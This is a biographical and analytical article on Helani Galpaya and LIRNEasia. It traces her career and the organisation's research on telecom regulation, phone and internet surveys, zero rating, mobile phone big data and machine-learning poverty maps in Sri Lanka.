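# Helani Galpaya of LIRNEasia: career, research and views on AI policy

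## Education, early posts and international appointments

Helani Galpaya is a policy researcher and the chief executive of LIRNEasia, a non-profit research organisation in Colombo, Sri Lanka, that studies digital and other infrastructure policy across the Asia-Pacific. She trained in computer science and technology policy, worked in banking and consulting in the United States, and then joined Sri Lanka's government computing agency before moving to LIRNEasia, which she has led since January 2013. Her early research there covered telecom regulation and government services delivered by phone. She now also works on the governance of data, online platforms and algorithms. Most of the public information about her career comes from LIRNEasia's own website and annual reports, which give little detail about events before 2007.

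### LIRNEasia

LIRNEasia is short for Learning Initiatives on Reforms for Network Economies. Rohan Samarajiva, a communications scholar and former telecom regulator, launched the organisation in September 2004 and ran it for its first eight years. He had taught at Ohio State University and served as Sri Lanka's director general of telecommunications in 1998 and 1999, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Rohan Samarajiva*, a profile from his time as a fellow of its India centre. In 2002 the Sri Lankan government invited him back to lead a programme of infrastructure reforms. LIRNEasia's *Annual Report 2012-13* (2013) describes the organisation as one outcome of that invitation. Its research began in India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Indonesia and expanded to the Philippines, Thailand and Pakistan in 2006, according to an Indian newspaper article that LIRNEasia (2006) reproduced.

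LIRNEasia is legally a non-profit company with no power over anybody, so its influence depends on whom it can persuade. Its main intended audience is senior policymakers, regulators and senior executives of information and communication technology (ICT) firms, above all telephone operators. Journalists and opinion leaders come second, because the first group pays attention to them. LIRNEasia was already taking this approach at the end of its first year. On 19 December 2005, its researchers presented their findings at a Colombo hotel to the heads of Sri Lanka's telecom operators, the regulator, donors, investment analysts and reporters (LIRNEasia, 2005). One talk covered how Sri Lankans and Indians living on less than 100 dollars a month used the telephone. International agencies were not an intended audience, although the staff worked from the start with the International Telecommunication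 Union (ITU), the UN's telecom agency, on statistics.

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) was LIRNEasia's main funder in 2004-05, and infoDev, a unit of the World Bank, contributed a smaller share, according to a report at the time by APC, a network of groups working on internet access and rights. IDRC is a public corporation that the Canadian Parliament created in 1970 to help developing countries apply science and technology to their own problems, according to its *Annual Report 2006–2007* (2007).

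Five years later, LIRNEasia still depended as heavily on IDRC. In its *Annual Report 2009-10* (2010), Samarajiva wrote that the organisation had no endowment or core funding, that IDRC was "the dominant donor by far", and that LIRNEasia had "failed on the sustainability front". The search for other donors had produced only one notable sum, 75,000 dollars from a research arm of the telecom group Telenor towards a survey of phone use. He wrote that the choice was to raise funds or "gracefully exit". Because annual reports are usually promotional, this admission is easier to believe than the successes reported alongside it. IDRC's flexible terms did help LIRNEasia, which was funded project by project, to continue its lines of research between grants.

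By July 2010, LIRNEasia named Britain's Department for International Development as a second main funder (LIRNEasia, 2010). In the 2012-13 financial year it had nine funders, including the Ford Foundation, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Bank. For the World Bank, it ran a centre in Fiji that served telecom regulators in 14 Pacific island countries. IDRC remained a funder, and in February 2025 Galpaya spoke about research it had funded at a Canadian business conference in Singapore, according to a post in LIRNEasia's *Helani Galpaya Archives*.

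LIRNEasia calls itself "pro-poor, pro-market", meaning that it judges policies by their effect on poor people and relies on competition wherever markets work. Galpaya expressed the pro-market view when the government made Samarajiva chair of its ICT agency. On *Helani Galpaya*, the page of her own posts, she praised him as a believer in "what government does NOT have to do" where private firms, working markets and civil society are there to do it. This stance is awkward because LIRNEasia studies telephone operators, addresses its research to them and, in Telenor's case, has received money from one. Telenor's contribution was small next to IDRC's, and the research did not always please the industry. In a report to IDRC that was not peer reviewed by the funder, LIRNEasia said its tests of broadband price and quality had led providers to change misleading advertisements.

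### From Massachusetts to Colombo

Galpaya holds a BA in computer science, cum laude, from Mount Holyoke College and an MSc in Technology and Policy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her official biography, LIRNEasia's *Helani Galpaya*, also lists jobs at Citibank and Merrill Lynch in New York and Miami, and a management consulting job in New York at Booz & Co, formerly Booz Allen Hamilton. The years of her degrees and jobs are unknown, as are the subject of any MIT thesis and whether she worked in banking before or after MIT.

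Galpaya next worked for the ICT Agency of Sri Lanka, the government body that carried out the 83-million-dollar e-Sri Lanka programme with World Bank money. The programme aimed to spread computing and internet access through the country and to move government services online. Officials designed it in 2002 and 2003, among them Samarajiva, then a team leader at the Ministry for Economic Reform, Science and Technology. He was also a founding director of the ICT Agency from 2003 to 2005. It is not known whether he and Galpaya overlapped there, but she was carrying out a plan he had helped design.

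E-Sri Lanka included about 500 Nenasalas, village centres with shared computers. LIRNEasia (2008) reported that volunteers at one of them, in the eastern district of Ampara, ran an internet radio station over a connection of 128 kilobits a second. E-Sri Lanka also included the Government Information Center, which people could ring on 1919 to ask about public services. Samarajiva and Galpaya singled out the center as a good example in an invited comment for a UN regional planning journal, a piece that LIRNEasia's *Rohan Samarajiva Archives* mentions.

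In late 2009 Brazil's government invited Galpaya to share the lessons of e-Sri Lanka, which prompted Samarajiva to look back at the programme. In a post collected in *Rohan Samarajiva*, his blog archive, he wrote that its design had broken new ground at the time, but he left open whether it had delivered in its original five years. Neither he nor Galpaya was a neutral judge, since one had helped design the programme and the other had worked on its implementation.

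The date on which Galpaya joined LIRNEasia is unknown. Her time at the ICT Agency cannot have begun before 2003, when the agency started, and by August 2007, when the UN journal came out, LIRNEasia was describing her as a member of its staff. According to the oldest page of LIRNEasia's *Helani Galpaya Archives*, she represented the organisation at several events that autumn. She presented a method for assessing telecom regulation at a conference in Virginia in September, spoke at the University of Southern California in October and addressed the UN's Internet Governance Forum in November. In December she was in Macao with a paper on bringing government services to the poor by telephone, subtitled "dial-a-Gov?", for which LIRNEasia announced an award. The paper continued the subject of her work at the ICT Agency, which had also been one of LIRNEasia's funders.

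Galpaya was chief operating officer by 3 February 2009, when she presented survey results in the Philippines. The July 2010 report to IDRC lists her second on the research team, after Samarajiva, and also as indicators specialist. Indicators are statistics used to compare countries' telephone markets or regulators. She also taught the subject, and in October 2009 she took part in a course in Bangkok, run jointly with the ITU, on measuring how households use ICT.

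Until January 2013, Samarajiva was both chair and chief executive of LIRNEasia. Galpaya then became chief executive, while he stayed on as chair and continued to work on particular projects. In the annual report they both signed, they called the change "long-planned", and nothing in the record points to a crisis. Galpaya was an unsurprising choice, as she had been chief operating officer for about four years. LIRNEasia was small, with 23 employees that financial year, ten of them part-time, as well as four consultants and nine research fellows, most of them in other Asian countries. In the same year, it widened its range of funders and began its first research on big data, meaning very large sets of digital records. Galpaya does not deserve sole credit for either, because Samarajiva was still chief executive for most of that year.

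### Outside appointments

LIRNEasia's founders had focused on national governments, but Galpaya's outside roles are mostly international. Her LIRNEasia biography separates current roles from past ones, but it is undated and still lists the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which has since closed, as the backer of one fund. Roles listed as current may therefore have ended.

Galpaya sat on the editorial board of *Information Technologies and International Development*, a journal about the use of ICT in poorer countries. She also advised a working group on the gender divide at the UN Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up to press for wider internet access. Both of these early roles have ended, and their start dates are unknown. She later joined a second group at the commission, on building countries' capacity in AI. The OECD's undated speaker page, *Helani Galpaya*,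 lists this role, but LIRNEasia's biography of her does not, so it has probably ended too.

In July 2017 Galpaya joined the board of the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which promotes better data for tracking the UN's development goals. The network dates from 2015 and has more than 250 members, including governments, companies, charities and UN agencies, according to *LIRNEasia CEO appointed to Board of Global Partnership for Sustainable Data* (2017) in the Colombo newspaper Daily FT. The UN Foundation hosts it, and the other 16 board members included the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina J. Mohammed. The board first met on 22 September that year. LIRNEasia had by then spent five years on research with mobile phone records, which the newspaper presented alongside the appointment. LIRNEasia's biography of Galpaya lists her as a current board member, which makes this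 the longest-running of the roles with a known starting date.

A year later, Galpaya joined the Multistakeholder Advisory Group of the Internet Governance Forum, which helps plan the forum's annual meeting. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners debate internet policy at these meetings but take no binding decisions. Galpaya had been speaking there since 2007. The Internet Governance Forum's *Galpaya, Helani* dates the appointment to 2018 and also lists an advisory seat with an Argentine policy centre, CIPPEC, on a project about the sharing economy and local development. She has since left the advisory group. She is also a former member of a working group on innovation and commercialisation at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that drew on outside experts.

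By September 2023, Galpaya was on the 19-member steering committee of the International Observatory on Information and Democracy, a role that LIRNEasia lists as current. The committee oversees a report that gathers and assesses research on problems in the supply of news and information. The Forum on Information and Democracy, the observatory's parent body, has likened the observatory's work to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The two do similar work, but the observatory lacks the authority that the climate panel gets from its member governments, which approve its summaries line by line.

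By February 2024 Galpaya was also on the advisory board of a Delhi research centre on the digital economy, which the Indian economics institute ICRIER founded with Prosus, a global consumer internet group. The centre publishes an annual assessment of India's digital economy. LIRNEasia's biography of her does not mention this seat, and it is unknown whether she still holds it. The biography does list a current seat, without a starting date, on the Working Group on Shared Societies of the Club de Madrid, a forum of former presidents and prime ministers. The Club de Madrid now presents its work on inequality and inclusion under the heading *Social Justice and Development*, as part of its strategy for 2026 to 2028, so the group may have changed its name or form.

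The most uncertain case is the Women in the Digital Economy Fund. On 6 March 2024 CARE (2024), the aid organisation that helped to manage the fund, announced that Galpaya was one of nine members of the fund's first advisory council. The fund was then a five-year, 60-million-dollar effort by USAID and the Gates Foundation to narrow the gap between men's and women's use of the internet. The council was to advise on what should count as evidence, which problems to tackle first and how wide the programme should be. *USAID Announces New Partners to the Women in the Digital Economy Fund*, a release reposted by Uprising of Women in Philanthropy, reports that by that autumn USAID had put in 50.5 million dollars and the other partners 32.6 million. About three-fifths of the money therefore came from USAID, which the US government dismantled the following year.

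The SheConnects Digital Accelerator, which supports projects to get women online in India and sub-Saharan Africa, closely resembles the fund but runs without USAID. According to CARE's *SheConnects Digital Accelerator*, CARE and the GSMA Foundation, the charitable arm of the mobile operators' association, manage the African part with Gates Foundation support. In India, the Reliance Foundation, another of the old fund's partners, helped announce the accelerator in July 2026. Companies can get up to two years of technical help, as the old fund offered in 2024. The recipients listed in GSMA's *SheConnects Digital Accelerator* include the Digital Empowerment Foundation and a Vodacom subsidiary, and people from both organisations had sat on the council with Galpaya. This overlap suggests that the accelerator is the fund's successor under a new name, but neither CARE nor the GSMA mentions the old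 fund or any advisory council in presenting it. It is unknown whether Galpaya still advises it.

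## Research on telecom regulation and internet use

In her early years at LIRNEasia, Galpaya mainly studied how well Asian governments regulated telephone companies and how low-income people used phones and the internet. She asked experts to score the regulation, and studied phone use through interviews and household surveys. She did nearly all of this work with others, and both lines of research began under Samarajiva.

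### Scoring telecom regulation

The Telecom Regulatory Environment (TRE) assessment is a short questionnaire about how well a country regulates its phone companies. Samarajiva devised it with a colleague in 2003, and Galpaya helped to turn it into a comparison between countries. In *Telecom Regulatory Environment (TRE) assessment*, Samarajiva, Galpaya and colleagues (2007) explained the method and reported scores from India, Indonesia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. They reasoned that networks need a lot of investment, and that investors demand higher returns where they expect the government to treat them unfairly or unpredictably. They set out to measure opinion because that expectation is partly a matter of opinion.

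Respondents rated six aspects of regulation from 1 (highly ineffective) to 5 (highly effective), separately for fixed lines and mobiles. The six were market entry, meaning how openly the state grants licences; access to scarce resources, above all radio spectrum; interconnection, the terms on which rival networks carry each other's calls; price regulation; regulation of anti-competitive practices; and universal service, the schemes that pay for phones in places operators would otherwise neglect. The researchers took most of the list from a World Trade Organization text on telecom regulation, adding prices and leaving out the regulator's independence. They kept the form short enough to complete in five minutes so that chief executives would answer it themselves rather than hand it to a junior.

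The respondents came from four groups: the telecom industry; banks, investment houses and others whose business depended on it; researchers, consultants and lawyers; and a public-interest group that included journalists, phone users' associations, former officials and donors. Each group had equal weight in the final score, however many of its members replied. The survey team multiplied each answer by T/(4c), where T is the number of respondents in the country and c the number in that person's group. The average for each aspect lies between 1 and 5, and the six averages add up to a total between 6 and 30. The team treated the midpoint, 18, as the threshold for good performance.

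Pakistan scored highest of the five, with 17.9 for mobiles and 17.6 for fixed lines, but still fell just short. The researchers credited reforms that Pakistan had begun in 2003. New mobile operators had clear procedures and published fees, officials had 30 days to process an application for spectrum, and neither the courts nor the government had overturned the regulator's decisions.

Forty people replied in Pakistan. Fourteen came from the industry and had a weight of 0.71 each, while two came from finance and had a weight of 5 each. If one of those two had scored every mobile item one point higher, Pakistan's total would have risen by about three-quarters of a point and passed the threshold. The researchers recommended at least ten respondents per group, which only Sri Lanka had.

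The survey's informed respondents gave India the lowest marks for universal service, even though its universal service fund was the second largest in the world. The researchers attributed this to the state company BSNL receiving most of the money. Sri Lanka, which did very little to promote universal service, received the highest mark for fixed lines.

The scores do not measure whether the regulation works. An established operator may be content with licensing rules that keep rivals out, and a regulator may score badly because it explains sound decisions poorly. The researchers dropped a sixth country, Thailand, partly because a telecom scandal was at its height there and may have lowered the scores. India scored better than Indonesia but had fewer phone lines per person. In the paper's one attempt to connect scores with investment, the researchers wrote that Pakistan had received 36 times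 as much foreign investment as India, but the sums they gave, $721 million and $200 million, make it 3.6 times. They acknowledged that it would take several years of scores to establish how perception and investment were related.

LIRNEasia repeated the survey in 2008 and 2011 and added broadband. It reported that Galpaya presented the 2008 results, from eight countries, at a conference in Perth in 2009. Indonesian experts had rated every aspect of their regulatory environment below the midpoint of 3, according to LIRNEasia's *Why Indonesian telecom experts feel their regulatory environment so miserable* (2008). Entry to the mobile market scored highest, at 2.95. It fell below the midpoint even though nine operators were already competing, which suggests that the experts were judging how the state granted licences more than how many it had granted. In *India, Pakistan and Indonesia have improved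 telecom regulatory environments since 2008* (2011), LIRNEasia reported that respondents to the 2011 survey saw improvement in those three countries and decline in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the Philippines.

### Phone use among the poor

LIRNEasia's surveys of phone use among the poor were called Teleuse@BOP. BOP stands for "bottom of the pyramid", which here means the lowest two of the five classes market researchers use to group people by education and employment. The 2006 round covered India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand and represented 397 million people aged 18 to 60. In every country, at least 92% of the people interviewers approached had used a phone in the previous three months, though that count included some better-off people. Only 2.6% of the poor had used the internet, ranging from 0.3% in India to 10.4% in Thailand. Many of the poor were borrowing phones.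 *Teleuse at the Bottom of the Pyramid*, a paper on the study, reports very high access to phones but low ownership, and estimates that the five countries could gain close to 150 million poor subscribers by mid-2008.

By 2007, Asian governments were moving services online and building telecentres, such as Sri Lanka's Nenasalas, where poor people could use them. Sri Lanka had put 7.5 million dollars into a network of 200 centres and then raised its target to 1,000. In *Taking e-Government to the Bottom of the Pyramid*, Galpaya, Samarajiva and Soysa (2007) concluded from the survey that telecentres were the wrong channel, because about half of the intended users had never heard of the internet. The centres' finances were also shaky. Sri Lanka's planners expected phone calls to bring in about 60% of early revenue, but people who bought their own phones would stop paying for calls at a telecentre.

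Galpaya and her co-authors proposed delivering government services by phone, starting with information and simple transactions. More demanding tasks, such as a passport application with a photograph, could stay on the internet. They argued that small applications were less likely to fail, and that civil servants would resist them less than they would resist rebuilding whole departments. Galpaya was the paper's first author, and some of its criticism was of her former employer, which ran the Sri Lankan telecentres.

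Galpaya has used the results of LIRNEasia's systematic review of mobile phones and rural livelihoods, though she did not co-write it. For *Mobile-phone interventions for improving economic and productive outcomes*, Stork, Kapugama and Samarajiva (2015) screened existing research and kept the most robust studies. They found the strongest evidence of effects where a network arrived for the first time. In rural South Africa, coverage raised the likelihood of a person having a job by 33.7% within a year. In Peru, spending had risen by nearly 44.6% six years after coverage arrived.

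Only one study of phone ownership gave credible results. It found that buying a phone raised the growth rate of consumption per head by 11 to 17% among poor farm households in the Philippines. Randomised trials of services such as crop prices or farming advice by phone found no effect, although the trials were short and the services were free. According to LIRNEasia, Galpaya cited the review at an ITU event in Budapest in 2015 to make a point about network rollout and good regulation. The evidence for network coverage supports her point. The review supports her 2007 proposal less, because Stork and colleagues had the most trouble finding benefits from services delivered by phone, though farming advice and government services differ.

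### AfterAccess

By February 2015, LIRNEasia had stopped surveying internet use in every country except Myanmar, according to its *Replication is the highest form of flattery* (2015). It resumed the surveys in 2017 with AfterAccess, a joint project with two sister networks, Research ICT Africa and Latin America's DIRSI. In April 2018, Galpaya presented results from 16 countries to a UN trade meeting in Geneva (*Conditions and incidence of E-commerce in the Global South countries*, 2018). The final dataset covered 23 countries and 46,746 face-to-face interviews of about 90 minutes each, conducted from April 2017 to January 2019, according to Daily FT's *Seven new facts we learnt about mobile and internet use*. LIRNEasia's *AfterAccess Asia Report 3.0* (2019) covers the seven Asian countries: Bangladesh, Cambodia, India, Myanmar, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

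Unlike the 2006 survey, AfterAccess covered people of all incomes, aged 15 to 65, so that its results could represent whole countries. Research ICT Africa designed the sampling. According to the ITU's entry on the project, field teams list the households in each selected small area and draw the sample from that list. Samples ranged from 1,200 to 5,000 people per country. The target margin of error was about 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, according to LIRNEasia's *AfterAccess*. This margin applies to national percentages, while figures for smaller groups, such as rural women who are online, are less precise.

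The best-known result came from Bangladesh, where LIRNEasia reported that only 13% of people aged 15 to 65 had ever used the internet or social media by late 2017, although 45% owned a device that could connect. At least 32% therefore owned such a device but had never gone online, so lacking a device cannot have been their main obstacle. In Nepal, 72% owned a mobile phone, a higher share than in some wealthier neighbouring countries. In Cambodia, 26% of internet users said they had experienced harassment online.

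In May 2019, Galpaya presented LIRNEasia's AfterAccess findings on Sri Lanka to the country's minister for digital infrastructure. Internet and smartphone use were lower than the country's income would suggest. According to LIRNEasia's *AfterAccess findings from Sri Lanka released in Colombo today (Event Report)* (2019), 63% of people aged 15 to 65 had never used the internet, about the same as in the much poorer Cambodia and Nepal. Only 47% of mobile phones in Sri Lanka were smartphones, compared with 52% in Nepal.

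A later LIRNEasia survey of 2,500 people found that 44% of Sri Lankans aged 15 and over were internet users in 2021. The earlier survey implies that 37% had ever been online. The real growth was probably more than seven points, because the later survey included people over 65 and counted only users rather than everyone who had ever tried the internet, and both differences probably lower its figure. Aliasger (2026), in *40.3 per cent of Sri Lankans still “offline” in 2025*, cites an estimate from the statistics site DataReportal of 13.9 million users at the end of 2025, or about 60% of the population. This estimate does not come from a LIRNEasia survey, so it is only a rough guide to the change since 2021.

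LIRNEasia surveyed 2,000 households in Pakistan and found that 69% of people aged 15 to 65 did not know what the internet was, The Express Tribune's *Most Pakistanis unaware of the internet* (2018) reported. The country's telecom regulator, which had helped LIRNEasia carry out the research, complained that the survey gave a "dismal picture" of phone coverage, according to Dawn's *Most Pakistanis do not know what the internet is* (2018). LIRNEasia states in its *AfterAccess Archives* that its surveys should not be compared with supply-side figures. Both sets of figures can be right, because regulators usually count subscriptions, and one person can have several, whereas a survey counts people.

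### Facebook users who said they were not online

People may not understand a survey question the way its author does. Galpaya ran into this problem in Indonesia in 2011 or early 2012, when poor phone users she interviewed told her that they did not use the internet and then said that they used Facebook on their phones. "It seemed that in their minds, the Internet did not exist; only Facebook", according to LIRNEasia's *Facebook Internet* (2012).

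Christoph Stork, later the lead author of the systematic review, separately noticed the same thing in Africa. In survey data from Research ICT Africa, more people reported using Facebook than reported using the internet, a gap of 3 to 4% of mobile phone users. In a comment on LIRNEasia's *More Facebook users than Internet users in South East Asia* (2014), Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa recalled that a 2012 pilot survey had found several people who said they used Facebook but not the internet. Her team then changed the questionnaire to count anyone who used Facebook as an internet user by default.

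In its 2014 post, LIRNEasia looked for the pattern in national statistics. It compared Facebook's advertising figures with the ITU's figures for internet users and found more Facebook users than internet users in all four South East Asian countries it checked, including four times as many in Myanmar. LIRNEasia concluded too quickly that Facebook users were not reporting their internet use. Stork replied that some people have two accounts, that abandoned accounts may still count as active, and that Facebook's data were newer than the census data. The ITU's figures for Myanmar and the Philippines were also its own estimates and probably did not come from surveys, so wrong answers from respondents are unlikely to explain the gap there.

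The news site Quartz then tested the observation for its article *Millions of Facebook users have no idea they're using the internet*, published in early 2015. A polling company asked 500 people in Indonesia and 500 in Nigeria by text message whether they had used the internet in the previous 30 days and whether they had used Facebook. Among Facebook users, 11% in Indonesia and 9% in Nigeria said they had not used the internet. More than half of this group said they never followed links out of Facebook, compared with a quarter or less of those who knew they were using both.

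The finding about links rests on a few dozen answers in each country, since 11% of the Facebook users in a sample of 500 is at most 55 people. Quartz warned against applying the percentages to whole populations. Still, the confusion seems to be real, because researchers keep finding it by different methods. In a later Pew Research Center survey, 6% of South Africans said they used Facebook but not the internet, according to Statista's *Share who say they don't use the internet*.

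The problem also applies to AfterAccess. The Bangladeshi figure is fairly reliable, since it covers social media as well as the internet. The Pakistani figure is more doubtful, because some of the people counted as not knowing what the internet was may have known it under another name.

### Zero rating

The confusion over Facebook mattered most in the argument about zero rating, the practice of not charging for the data that chosen websites or apps use. Facebook's version, first called Internet.org and then Free Basics, gave phone users free access to a text-only Facebook and a few other services. Critics feared that poor people would start with these services and never move on to the rest of the internet. In *Zero Rating*, an autumn 2015 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Galpaya argued that regulators should not ban the practice.

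She accepted that some people never went beyond Facebook, but she had seen this in 2011 and knew of no evidence that free data had made it more common. She also saw little systematic evidence that zero rating harmed competition where many operators were fighting for customers. By her count, most Asian countries had six or more mobile broadband operators. A national survey that LIRNEasia had carried out in Myanmar earlier that year provided some evidence of benefit. Among users whose operator offered free Facebook, 49% had taken it up, compared with a national average of 20% for any social media app.

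She thought the best protection was competition at every stage, from international cables to devices and apps. Regulators could publish connection speeds, so that customers could leave an operator that slowed down everything outside the free zone, and they could forbid exclusive deals between an operator and one content company. If they insisted on going further, they could put a time limit on free offers or make the first click outside the free zone free. A free first click would have let users of Facebook's service open a result from their free Google searches without paying.

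Gillwald's respondents who did not know they were online were using Facebook Zero, an earlier free version, so their confusion may have been related to zero rating, at least in Africa. The Myanmar comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who notice an offer of free Facebook are probably keener on social media to begin with. Galpaya wanted regulators to hold back partly because many of them were weak, but her alternative would require those same regulators to monitor speeds, check contracts and spot harm in time to act.

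Supporters of net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all content alike, objected to charging different prices for different content, whether or not it caused measured harm. As CDT (2016), an American digital rights group, summarised their argument, such pricing breaks the principle, so governments should prohibit it. Their practical worry was that operators and large platforms would decide which services poor people could afford to see. John Naughton of the Guardian, quoted by Quartz, rejected the idea that some access is better than none. He wrote that public policy should aim at access to the whole internet, "not some corporate-controlled alcove".

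In April 2015 India's telecom regulator, TRAI, received 1.2 million responses to a consultation on net neutrality, and after an activists' campaign many of them called for a ban on Internet.org. Companies including the online retailer Flipkart and the broadcaster NDTV withdrew from the service. LIRNEasia's submission took a position "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum". In 2016 TRAI prohibited operators from charging different prices for data based on content, which ended Free Basics in India.

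Galpaya, who had led LIRNEasia's work on the issue, was frustrated and wrote afterwards that "no amount of evidence" seemed able to convince the critics, according to LIRNEasia's *zero rating Archives*. She pointed out that poor people were saving money by using the free Facebook instead of calls and text messages. But she had called the evidence thin a few months earlier, and more of it would not have persuaded people who objected to the gatekeeper on principle. A4AI (2016), an alliance that campaigns for cheaper internet access, also thought the debate had too little data, so it surveyed 1,000 mobile internet users in each of eight countries.

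LIRNEasia then did its own research in Myanmar and India, funded by Mozilla and others. From focus groups in Myanmar, Galpaya and Peter Cihon reported that most active users of free content also used Google, news sites and other apps. Focus groups cannot show how common this was nationally, but the finding counts against the strongest form of the critics' fear, that users would stay inside the free zone. However, many respondents did not know that Free Basics contained anything besides Facebook, which weakens Facebook's case for it as a source of health and job information.

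Galpaya drew on this work in a longer paper for the Global Commission on Internet Governance. According to LIRNEasia (2017), it treats zero rating as a subsidy and weighs its effects on market power, privacy, security and fairness in countries where nearly everyone pays by the amount of data they use. LIRNEasia has also said that an operator that makes all music streaming free, whoever provides it, does less harm than one that favours a single provider, a distinction Galpaya's 2015 post only touched on.

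The OECD's *The effects of zero rating* is close to Galpaya's position. It finds that the practice can leave consumers better or worse off, and it advises regulators to judge cases individually and to look at competition among both internet providers and content companies. The result of such an assessment in Myanmar would have been mixed. Three operators were competing hard for customers and a fourth was on its way, but Facebook dominated what people did online. Galpaya told an interviewer in 2017 that in Myanmar and many other developing countries "Facebook is the internet, whether it's free or not".

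## How the work came to include data and AI

LIRNEasia's early surveys asked people how they used their phones. In the research cycle that began in September 2012, it also started to study the records phones leave behind, and much of its work on AI grew out of that project. Its research on online speech and internet-based jobs later moved towards data and AI too. Galpaya was chief executive for nearly all of this period, but colleagues did most of the research on data and AI, while she mainly ran the organisation and presented the results.

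### Phone records and the plan for Colombo

A phone network creates a record whenever a customer makes a call, sends a text, goes online or tops up credit. Operators keep these transaction-generated data for billing, but a call record also includes the time and the base station, or mast, that handled the call. By December 2013 several Sri Lankan operators had given LIRNEasia such records with the phone numbers disguised, according to a presentation by LIRNEasia (2013). LIRNEasia could not match the disguised numbers to the real ones.

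Samarajiva led the project, and Sriganesh Lokanathan led the research team. They preferred basic phone records to data from smartphones, which in 2015 belonged mostly to richer people. A city that used smartphone sensors to find potholes, for example, might repair only the streets where the rich drove.

In *Big Data to Improve Urban Planning* (2015), Samarajiva, Lokanathan and colleagues used mobile phone call records to estimate where people lived and worked. They defined home hours as 9 pm to 5 am and working hours as 10 am to 3 pm, based on average movement patterns. They matched each base station to a division, a local administrative area. For each SIM card, they counted the days on which it appeared in each division during home hours, and took the division with the most days as the owner's home. They estimated workplaces in the same way, using working hours. They counted days rather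 than calls so that a burst of calls from one place would not distort the result. Because a phone leaves no call record between uses, they combined several months of data.

They found that commuters made up 47% of Colombo's daytime population. People from ten nearby divisions accounted for 27%, and the rest of the commuters came from further away. In Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte, on the city's eastern border, almost a quarter of residents spent the working day in Colombo. The researchers argued that the city and these ten divisions should plan transport, water supply and flood control together. They put the combined population at 2.04 million, about twice the population of the area in a 2011 government proposal. Their total leaves out the division of Moratuwa, and the figures in their table add up to 2.2 million when it is included.

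The team also used the records to map land use. In business areas, phone traffic peaked around midday and fell at weekends, while in residential areas it peaked at about 7 pm every day. An algorithm used these patterns to sort the base stations into commercial, residential and mixed groups, without labelled examples. The map showed businesses spreading far beyond the zones in Colombo's official plans. It could not show what kind of business was there, so planners would still have needed to visit.

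LIRNEasia's final report to IDRC, *Leveraging Mobile Network Big Data for Developmental Policy* (2017), compared the team's population estimates with the census. An improved method explained 77% of the variation in population between divisions, up from 59% with the original. However, a phone can switch base stations while its owner sits still, and most people's records were too sparse for the team to study crowds and foot traffic as it had hoped. Facebook and its partners had also released finer population maps, which made part of the work redundant.

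The government invited Lokanathan to help with the Western Region Megapolis plan, a scheme for transport and urban growth in the province around Colombo. According to LIRNEasia, planners used the phone data to stress the need to relieve congestion in the city and to support developing areas on the edge of the province that had strong links to neighbouring regions. In both cases the data seem to have strengthened arguments more than they changed decisions, and the only detailed account is LIRNEasia's own. LIRNEasia also reported that the Urban Development Authority kept asking for more analysis, including a study of commuting around Peliyagoda, which suggests that officials found the work useful.

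Galpaya is not an author of the 2015 paper, though the final report lists her on the research team as chief executive. She ran the organisation that did this work, but Samarajiva and Lokanathan deserve most of the credit for the research.

### From phone records to machine learning

LIRNEasia's Data, Algorithms and Policy team now does this kind of research. Its leader, Merl Chandana, previously worked in the analytics unit of a Sri Lankan ministry, which Lokanathan had advised. According to LIRNEasia's page *Merl Chandana*, he has used satellite images and machine learning to map urban growth and has studied how AI could improve Sri Lanka's ambulance service. He has also led a regional team for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assesses what governments in more than 140 countries have promised and are able to do.

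One of the team's main subjects is how to find the people who most need state support. Gayani Hurulle, another LIRNEasia researcher, argued during Sri Lanka's economic crisis that cash payments had to be large enough and reach everyone in need, according to LIRNEasia's *Gayani Hurulle*. LIRNEasia also ran an IDRC-funded, nationally representative survey of 10,000 households about social safety nets, according to its *Nipuni Habaragamuwa*.

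In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) tested whether phone and satellite data could find the poorest places without a new census. They used call records and satellite data from 2013 to rank 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, Sri Lanka's smallest administrative units. For comparison, they built an index of household assets and living conditions from the 2012 census. Their main model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They trained it on 80% of the country's larger divisions, tested it on the other 20% and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits.

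The model found 83% of the small divisions that the index placed in the poorest quarter, while choosing those with the least light at night found 45%. But when the researchers trained the model on the other eight provinces and tested it on the Northern Province, which the civil war had badly affected, it found only 46% of the poorest quarter there. A national average would not show this failure, and good targeting matters a great deal in that region.

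The index is also an imperfect guide to poverty. Of the 25 larger divisions with the highest rates of poverty by household spending, the index placed only 17 among its poorest 25. A model could therefore match the index perfectly and still miss many poor places. In the October post *RECON-SL*, Ariyaratne (2026) presented the study as an example of LIRNEasia's work to help target social assistance. The study is so far a test on 13-year-old data, and Algama and colleagues advise against using a low score alone to deny support to a household.

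They also acknowledge that the study has no record of whether phone users consented to this use of their data, or of any ethics review. Disguising phone numbers does not fully protect users' privacy, because a person's movements can be distinctive enough to identify them.

### Rules for sharing data

LIRNEasia's 2013 plans included privacy guidelines for how operators should collect, use and share phone data, and by 2017 it had turned a draft into legal language. It later studied partnerships in which companies share data with public bodies. According to LIRNEasia, Galpaya told an ITU symposium in Geneva in September 2024 that such partnerships depend on trust, skills, funding, technical design and policy.

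The largest project on the subject is Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia, or D4DAsia, which IDRC also funded. According to LIRNEasia's *Data Governance*, researchers examined data governance in India, Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand. They looked at written law and informal practice, and added a case study of South Korea's data protection system. The Sri Lankan report covers laws that give people access to data, as well as rules on moving data between systems and across borders.

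The project focuses on how governments' aims for data can conflict. Publishing more government data can help researchers and businesses but also expose private information, and strict privacy rules can limit the data available for developing AI. LIRNEasia's *Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia* (2025) compares how countries handle conflicts among privacy, competition, open data, cybersecurity and AI policies. In November 2025 a LIRNEasia fellow took the findings to a meeting of South Asian telecom regulators in Islamabad, according to LIRNEasia's *Democratic Development Archives*.

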